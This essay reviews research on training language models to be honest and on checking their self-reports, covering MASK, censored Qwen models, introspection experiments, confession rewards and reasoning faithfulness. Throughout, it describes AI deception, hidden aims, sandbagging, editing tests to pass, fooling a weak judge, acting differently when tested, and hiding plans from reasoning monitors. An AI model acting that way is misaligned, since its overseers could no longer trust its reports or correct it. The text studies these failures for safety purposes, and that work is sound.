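The 27% does not estimate how often Claude is honest in ordinary use. For the harmful requests, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral version and incorrectly in the harmful one, so its honesty rate there began at 0%. The best combination of training and prompting reached roughly 80% or more on MASK, the harmful requests and the coded instructions, but only 58% on the mathematics problems, and it did worst on the hidden goal. Success on MASK is weaker evidence that honesty spreads to new subjects,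 because some of the training examples resembled the MASK prompts.

Wang and colleagues are also less sure that the wrong answers to the mathematics problems were lies, because without the password the model might believe its mistakes. To test this, they had it write the user's next message. The imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, which suggests that the model could often recognise them, but also did so after 40% of the correct ones. Their definition of a lie includes statements that the model would recognise as false in most contexts, even if it was confused when it made them, so some of what they count as dishonesty may be closer to carelessness.

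Measuring the training's success required facts about the test subjects, although the training itself did not. For the mathematics problems and harmful requests, the researchers compared the model's answers with the correct ones. In the other three settings, they used a Claude model as a judge and gave it the information the tested model had, such as the decoded instruction.

### Training towards the model's own calm answers

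If a model answers a question correctly when it is calm and incorrectly when someone puts it under pressure, a developer can use the calm answer as the lesson. This is the idea behind consistency training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, collected proposals for reducing deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, from experienced researchers and from AI agents. The best human proposal and the best AI proposal both used it. The human proposal works as follows:

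1. Ask the model about 1,000 science questions, each in two or three neutral wordings, and collect about five answers to each question.
2. Keep a question only if nearly all the answers agree with one another and with the published answer.
3. Write versions of the question that press the model to deny the fact, to accept a false premise or to write down a falsehood, and favour those on which it gives in.
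4. Train the model to respond to each pressured version with its own answer to the plain version.

About a quarter of the pressured prompts push the model towards the truth instead. Without them, the model might simply learn to contradict its users.

The second step checks whether the model's neutral answers agree with each other, which suggests a stable belief, and whether they agree with the published answer, which shows that the belief is true. Honesty alone would require only the first check. A model that consistently said the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon would be honest to keep saying so under pressure. But training it to do so would teach it to defend a mistake, so the proposal discards such beliefs. It therefore relies on known facts in the same step that establishes what the model believes.

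The AI agents' best method used the model's own beliefs as well as lists of true and false facts. It planted either a true or a false statement in otherwise identical prompts. The model learned to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it could not do well by objecting to everything. On three parts of MASK, this method closed 82% (geometric mean) of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect scores. The agents' top method against deception also beat the untrained model on a separate deception benchmark they had not seen. The method they reported may have made the model worse at following instructions. Its score fell by about 10 points or more, although a drop of that size was within the margin of error.

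These gains are large, but they come from a small model, and the agents had tuned their methods over many attempts to raise MASK scores. The result on the separate benchmark is better evidence that the training taught the model something general. But that benchmark still tests how a model behaves under pressure to deceive, so it does not show what the model would say about a program whose bugs no engineer can find.

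Consistency training also assumes that the answer a model gives without pressure is honest. Chen and colleagues warn, citing another 2026 study, that the training can strengthen bad tendencies a model already has. It could teach a model that lies even without pressure to lie everywhere.

### Models that also lie when calm

Some widely used models give false answers to plain questions. Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these topics, the models may refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used these models to study dishonesty that researchers had not created for an experiment.

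The neutral questions in MASK would not work well here. A model that repeated the same official falsehood each time would appear to believe it, so the benchmark would count the falsehood as honest. Casademunt and colleagues instead infer what information the models have from their occasional correct answers. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models usually answered such questions falsely but sometimes answered correctly, which they could hardly have done without having the information.

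The researchers compiled a list of facts to score the answers against. They selected 90 questions on 12 subjects from a larger set that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had generated, then had GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model without this censorship, answer each one 20 times. They kept a statement if it appeared in at least three of the answers and a Google model confirmed it, which gave them more than 1,500 facts. For example, the facts for a question about how people in China commemorate the Tiananmen protests included candles and the image of the man who stood in front of the tanks. The method produces a usable standard, but on political subjects it treats a statement as true only if two American models agree on it.

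Casademunt and colleagues then fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on honesty examples like those that Wang and colleagues used. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if more answers stated it than contradicted it. In the smaller model, the share of facts revealed rose from 26% to 73%. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the model must already have had these facts. None of the methods they tried removed all the falsehoods.

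Honesty may not explain the whole improvement. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship. But honesty fell when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the answers with ones written by DeepSeek, another Chinese model. So the content of the examples matters, even when it has nothing to do with politics or honesty.

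One experiment comes close to testing whether truthful answers on checkable subjects lead to honesty elsewhere, although it used prompts instead of training. Before asking a model about a censored subject, the researchers showed it 16 of its own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions. The model then became much more truthful about the censored subject. However, showing it answers to random chat questions also produced a notable improvement. Most of the effect may therefore come from filling the prompt with earlier conversation, which seems to weaken the censorship, rather than from examples of truthfulness. Adding more than 16 correct answers made the method work less well, which is also hard to explain if the model was learning to be truthful from the examples.

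Another successful method was to drop the chat format and have the model continue a document. The document described a conversation with a censored Chinese AI, gave its evasive reply, and then introduced an answer from an "Unbiased AI". The model often filled in accurate information after that label. This shows that the model had the information, but it is weaker evidence that the model believed it. A model that can write both the official account and the uncensored one on request is like GPT-3 when it predicted the answers of both a scientist and a layperson. Anyone who calls the official account a lie has to explain why they think the model believes the other one.

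### Honesty training without an answer key

The experiments with honesty fine-tuning suggest that developers can teach a model some honesty about a subject without knowing the facts themselves. They can write training examples whose prompts contain the relevant truth, and the effect partly spreads to subjects the examples never mention. But the researchers could tell it had spread only because they knew the answers in their tests. On a subject where nobody knows the answers, a developer would see the model's statements change after honesty training but couldn't tell whether they had become more honest.

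A model's own judgement might fill part of this gap. Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model one of its own answers, presented as another model's, and asked whether it was accurate. The model identified falsehoods almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking it directly whether its last response had been inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model admitted to errors more often after truthful responses than after false ones. Wang and colleagues also found that models could recognise many of their own lies, and that honesty training improved this modestly. On average, models rated a random false statement as more suspicious than a random true one 82% of the time before the training and 88% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

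Casademunt and colleagues suggest that good lie detectors may remove the need for known facts in future honesty training. A developer could reward the bank's model for verdicts that it would also endorse when judging another model's work. This could extend the training to the double payment that the engineer missed, but the model might learn to give the same false verdict in both cases. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their detectors would still work if they were used in the reward, and they are unsure whether using them this way would be practical.

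## Can fact-checking reach claims about the model's own intentions and plans?

A travel company asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to speed up its booking page. Before starting, the agent says, "I intend to leave the customer database alone." No encyclopedia or search engine can confirm this, because whether the statement is true depends on the agent's internal state. Checking it requires the access to the agent's mind that training for truthfulness was supposed to make unnecessary.

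With statements about belief, truthfulness turns into honesty. "I believe S" is true if and only if the speaker believes S:

true("I believe S") ⇔ believes(S).

So a rule that the agent may say "I believe S" only when that is true comes to

states("I believe S") ⇒ believes(S).

If a model says "I believe X", the statement is true only if the model believes X, which is also the condition for the model to be honest in asserting X. A developer who could check such statements could therefore enforce honesty on any subject by asking "Do you believe that?" after every answer.

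The agent can also be wrong about itself without lying. It might sincerely expect to leave the database alone, even though its training has given it a strong habit of editing any table that slows a page down. A checker could tell this mistake from a lie only if it knew both what the agent is disposed to do and what the agent believes about its dispositions.

### Follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues call an AI's statements about itself self-regarding, and they largely concede that such statements are hard to fact-check. If researchers develop reliable tools for reading a model's internal states, evaluators might check these statements directly. Until then, evaluators have only indirect evidence, such as whether the AI's actions fit the beliefs it claims. We judge people in much the same way, but Evans and colleagues expect this evidence will often be insufficient for AI.

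They think this is acceptable if users understand which kind of statement they are hearing. "I think the new page is faster" could be a claim about the page's speed, which anyone can measure, or about the agent's opinion. If users hear a claim about the page while evaluators treat it as an opinion, the agent can say false things about the page without penalty. As one remedy, they suggest treating such a sentence as a claim about the page unless the agent has clearly ruled that out.

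Evans and colleagues recommend asking follow-up questions to catch misleading truths, a practice they call truthfulness amplification. This practice also relies on the agent's statements about itself. Suppose the agent reports that the page now loads in half the time, which is true only on the office network. The user can ask, "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?" or "Is that everything you know about the topic?" A truthful agent would have to own up or refuse to answer, and a refusal would look suspicious. But both questions are about the agent's own states, so evaluators can't readily tell whether it answered truthfully.

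Other follow-up questions avoid the difficulty. The user can ask whether a day of researching the topic would change their mind, or whether an independent firm of AI auditors would call the agent's report misleading. If the auditors have a long public record of rulings, the second question has a fairly clear answer, and the user could send them the report. Amplification therefore works best when the user can ask what an outside investigation would find instead of asking about the agent's motives.

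Follow-up questions can also catch ordinary errors. If the agent's mistakes on different questions are partly independent, a wrong answer will probably contradict some of its other answers. A deliberate falsehood is harder to catch this way, because a capable agent can keep its answers consistent.

### What could check each statement

Self-regarding statements differ a great deal in how far an outsider can check them. The coding agent might make any of these:

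| The agent says | It describes | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests" | past conduct | the log of commands |
| "I will not touch the database" | future conduct | waiting to see |
| "I nearly always report failing tests" | a general tendency | many trial runs |
| "I had noticed the security flaw when I wrote this" | internal computation | tools that read internal states |
| "If you tried to replace me, I would cooperate" | a plan for an event that may never occur | nothing outside the agent, if the event never occurs |

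An agent's claim about its own past conduct is an ordinary factual claim. If the agent says it ran the tests and the log shows no test command, the claim is false, and a program can penalise it like a wrong birth year. The developer only has to keep the log where the agent can't edit it. However, "I ran the tests to find bugs" adds a motive, and the log can't show whether the agent ran them for that reason or only to look thorough.

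Fact-checkers can test a model's claim about what it will do by waiting to see what it does. This works at least in training, where a task might last an hour and nothing real is at stake. In ordinary use, a company would learn that an agent's statement about its plans was false only after the agent had, for example, changed the company's database.

To check a tendency, the developer could give the agent 200 tasks, each with a failing test, and count how often it reports the failure. If it does so in 140 of them, a claim that it "nearly always" reports failures is false. Such trials are useful because models describe their tendencies badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. When the researchers asked directly, the average correlation was +0.04. It rose to +0.22 when the models had to choose between two situations. The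 models also understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them about AI assistants in general removed most of that understatement and gave a correlation of +0.16, higher than asking them about themselves. The researchers conclude that the little the models got right was mostly about AI assistants in general.

The trial runs give the developer a reference answer, so the developer can apply a truth reward to the agent's statements about its own tendencies. However, the 70% figure holds only for tasks like the 200 in the trial, and an agent that recognises a trial may behave differently in ordinary work.

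The finished code is the same whether or not the agent noticed the security flaw while writing it. Whether it noticed depends on what its network was computing at the time. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal workings, might find a signal that represents the flaw, but they would first have to establish what the signal means.

The promise to cooperate with being replaced is the hardest to check. The company can check it against the agent's conduct by sending the agent a fake replacement notice, but an agent that recognizes the fake may cooperate only because it knows it is being tested. A motive can leave just as little evidence. An agent that avoids the database because the company told it to behaves exactly like one that avoids it because the company is watching. To tell them apart, the company would have to watch the agent while making it believe that nobody was watching.

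### Changing the plan and training the sentence

Even when a model's statements about itself can be checked, rewarding it for true ones can go wrong, because it can often make a statement about its plans true by changing the plans. It can't do this with a statement about when the Tay Bridge collapsed.

Suppose the developer gives an agent up to 10 points for making a page faster and 4 points if its stated plan turns out to be true. The agent says it will leave the database alone, then discovers that the page is slow because the database lacks an index, a kind of lookup table. Adding the index would earn all 10 points for speed but make the statement false. A partial repair outside the database would earn 7 points for speed and 4 for the true statement, so the agent would score 11 points for the worse repair and 10 for the better one.

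The company may be happy with that if it regards the statement as a promise. But the reward doesn't show that the agent was honest, because an agent that meant to edit the database all along, and dropped the idea to get the 4 points, scores the same as one that never considered it. The easiest way to get the points is to announce plans too vague to break. A developer could reduce the damage by letting the agent announce a change of plan before acting on it. The company would then get a useful warning, though perhaps only a second before the agent acts.

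A developer can't check the sentence "I have no hidden aim", so when rewarding answers they must either ignore it or assume whether it is true. Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 100 have a hidden aim. Before any training on the question, 40 of those 100 admit to the aim when asked, and 9 of the other 900 wrongly admit to one. An agent that admits to a hidden aim therefore has a 40/49, or 82%, chance of having one. If the developer rewards denials until every agent gives one, a denial leaves the probability at the original 10%. The training has removed the 40 true admissions without necessarily removing any hidden aims. Rewarding admissions would make the answers just as uninformative, because every agent would learn to confess.

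Training a model on a sentence can also change the beliefs or aims that the sentence expresses. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families changed in conduct as well as wording, for example in how often they answered "I don't know" and how large a share they claimed in a negotiation. So rewarding agents for saying "I have no hidden aim" might make it true of some of them. The developer would still need other evidence to tell those agents from the ones that had only learned to say it.

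### Predicting one's own behaviour

A truth reward can only draw out self-knowledge that a model has or can acquire. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models know things about their own behaviour that an outside observer with the same data does not. They would ask, for instance, what the second letter of the model's reply would be if someone asked it to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They got the reference answer by giving the model that prompt and reading its reply, so they didn't need to examine its internal states.

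The models predicted their own behaviour poorly at first. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to predict a different one. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 31.8% accuracy. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately (36.6%) than GPT-4o predicted itself (49.4%). When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further fine-tuning, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they had given it no examples of predicting the new behaviour.

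The obvious interpretation is that the models introspect, meaning they get information about themselves from their own internal states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that an advantage like Llama's could instead come from differences between the two models, such as what they learned from their training data. The result with the changed GPT-4o is harder to explain this way, but it is also weaker, since the model was still wrong about two thirds of the time.

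The advantage disappeared on tasks closer to practical use, which matters more for the coding agent. Models could not predict properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer after a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical application, because anyone who wants to know what a model would do in one of these situations can run it.

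### Reporting how a decision was made

If the coding agent says that it chose a software library mainly for speed, it is describing the cause of its decision. Nobody can see that cause in the decision itself, but many decisions together can reveal it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) checked such reports this way, without reading internal states.

1. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between flats. Each character gives random weights, from −100 to +100, to five features, such as ceiling height.
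2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.
3. They had the models make new choices, and calculated from these the weights that the models were really using.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature.

The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not seen the choices, scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest found in people (about 0.80).

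The improvement also carried over to preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. For 100 new characters, the models had to rely on their own ideas of what each would like, and the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is the best evidence that training on checkable self-reports can improve other self-reports, though these were still reports of weights in choices between two options. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them.

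A model can make accurate choices and still report inaccurately on how it made them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B and versions of it saved during training. An early version chose as intended (a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights), but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it used. In a later version, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to give reports. In two smaller Qwen models, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the weights used, even though the models chose well.

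Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal difference between accurate and inaccurate reporters. They trained 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in the accuracy of their reports. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting seem to have drawn on some of the same information. The measure doesn't require knowing whether a report is true, or even reading it. If it worked more widely, it could help where no outside check exists, but it requires looking inside the model.

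### Detecting implanted thoughts

Researchers can also test a model's reports about its internal state by changing that state themselves, so that they know the right answer. Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activations as it processed a request to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

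At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't infer the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In the other 80% of trials with an injection, the model mostly didn't report it, or the injection affected its words without the model recognising why. Lindsey also warns that models may make up details they add about their supposed experience.

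In another test, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. So a model's report of its intentions can depend on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. But the model had not chosen the word in either case, so the experiment also shows how to make a model sincerely claim an intention it never had.

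Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that results like these do not yet establish introspection, which they say has two conditions. The model must use information about its internal states that nobody could get from the input alone. It must also represent those states *as* its own, instead of just responding to them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too high could detect tampering without representing anything about itself.

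They first re-examined experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers have calculated from its activations. In one experiment, the model is given a text that contradicts a fact it has learned, such as a text saying that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The label records which answer is stronger inside the model. In one version of this task, Gemma-3-27B chose the right label out of three 48% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time, so the model's success doesn't show that it used information about its internal state.

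Lindsey's test meets their first condition, because he injects the concept without changing the text. To examine the second, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any injection. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after being told how to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, rather than that someone has altered their activations. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might have done better.

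The first condition, that the report depends on the state it describes, matters more for judging whether a self-report is reliable. A user of the coding agent may not care whether the agent also represents that state as its own. An agent that infers its aims from its instructions would report them correctly in the normal case but miss a hidden aim, which is what the user is worried about. The confusion over prompts matters too, because if an agent answers "yes" to both an odd prompt and real tampering, its "yes" is weak evidence of tampering.

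Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a test to answer some of these objections. They inject a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, and the model has to name the position or say "none". Three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. They also found small groups of components that affect whether a model reports a change and which position it names. They treat detecting an anomaly as a form of introspection, as long as the anomaly is internal and causes the report in the right way.

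However, the task may be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a strong pattern into one of nine sentences. OLMo 3 32B identified the sentence 89.6% of the time, and a simple probe reading its activations did so 99.1% of the time. Even on an untrained network, a probe identified the sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Since the injection leaves such an obvious trace, a model's ability to find it is weak evidence that the model could report a subtler state, such as its reason for choosing a library.

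### Training on internal signals

If a developer can read an internal signal, they can check a model's report against it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, using signals simple enough to read exactly. In the main experiments, a small Llama model had to report how active one of its neurons was while the model processed a particular word.

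Ordinary fine-tuning on correct reports appeared to work, because the reports closely tracked the real values on new texts. Tang and colleagues then changed the neuron's value while the model was reading. For many neurons, especially those in later layers, the reports did not match the new value. The model had learned to estimate the neuron's value from something correlated with it, which the researchers call causal bypass. A runner could similarly learn to estimate her heart rate from the steepness of the hill. She would be right on most runs but wrong after taking a drug that slowed her heart.

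Including altered values in the training mostly fixed this, and usually made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill carried over to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

Tang and colleagues' result casts doubt on whether better interpretability would let a truth reward reach intentions. They had a perfect checker, yet ordinary training still taught the model to give accurate reports for the wrong reason. A coding agent trained this way to report its aims might describe the usual aims of coding agents, and pass every test until its own aims became unusual. To train on altered aims, the developer would have to find an aim in the network and change it. Nobody knows where to look for an intention such as leaving a database alone, whereas a neuron's activity is a number at a known place.

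### Rewarding confessions

Developers can start with misconduct that leaves a record. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a method in which a model completes a task and then, on request, writes a "confession" reporting whether it followed its instructions. A language model scores the confession only for accuracy, and the score doesn't change the reward for the task.

Rewarding the confession separately removes the usual reason to hide cheating. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 point for passing the tests, and does so by editing a test. If it lost the point by admitting this, denial would be the better strategy. With a separate reward, it keeps the point whatever it confesses, and earns another if the judge accepts the confession as accurate. If the judge accepts a true admission 90% of the time and a false denial 40% of the time, admitting earns 1.9 points on average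 and denying earns 1.4. Admitting is the better strategy as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

Joglekar and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model, and tested it in situations that differed from training and in which models sometimes made things up or exploited faults in the grading. The model already confessed fairly well before the training and did slightly better afterwards, but it is unclear whether it became more honest. The researchers looked for confessions that deliberately left something out and found none before or after training. If the model wasn't hiding anything, the training had little dishonesty to correct and may just have made the confessions more thorough.

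In a more telling experiment, the researchers trained a model on a writing task, and it learned to trick a weak judge into believing that its lines had the required number of words. The judge got worse at spotting the errors, but the model's confessions improved until it admitted nearly every wrong count. The researchers did not run the same training without confessions, so they can't say how much of the improvement the separate reward caused.

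Wang and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They tried to teach models to reserve a specially marked section of the reply for honesty. None of their versions worked better than training the model to be honest in general and then using the marked section without special training. The models lied in that section about the same information they lied about elsewhere. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a controlled study of how models report failures, also finds that such reporting is unstable under reinforcement learning.

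A reward for confessing could also produce false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested models for traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four such traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models confessed on at most 2.5%. A judge that can't rule out a trait may accept a false confession as honest.

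Confession training depends on what the judge can see. If the agent edited a test, the judge can compare the confession with the edited file. But the judge has nothing to compare with a confession about a plan the agent has not yet acted on, so the developer has to hope that the habit of confessing extends to plans.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes states a plan. A coding agent might write that a test is too hard to pass and that it will edit the test instead. Developers often reward only the final result, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the plan in its reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore one of the few places where an outsider might learn of an intention before the agent acts on it.

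The model's written reasoning can still leave out what caused its decision. In the usual test, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, such as a hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models can give plausible explanations that omit the real influence. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that newer models trained to reason at length don't always disclose it either. Tang and colleagues still cited this as a reason for caution in 2026.

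Plunkett and colleagues point out that these studies measure whether models mention an influence unprompted, not whether they could report it if asked. A model might leave out a hint because it has no information about the hint's effect, or because its training didn't encourage it to mention hints. Naming the right influence doesn't show that a model has such information either, since it can guess what would sway anyone.

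Many researchers consider it unsafe to train directly on a model's reasoning text, even to reward it for being true, because the model may learn to keep its real plans out of it. The reward would then produce reasoning that looks innocent, much as rewarding the sentence "I have no hidden aim" produces that sentence whether or not it is true. Plunkett and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, training models on separate questions about their decisions, where researchers can calculate the right answers, and then measuring whether the models' written reasoning becomes more faithful.

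Researchers can check an agent's stated reason for a choice by changing the circumstances. If the agent writes that it chose a library for its speed, they can edit the test results to make the library look slower and see whether the choice changes. They can also remove the name of the company that made the library. If the agent then picks a different one, the name mattered and the stated reason was at best incomplete. This method requires no access to the agent's beliefs, but it tests only the influences researchers have thought of and can vary.
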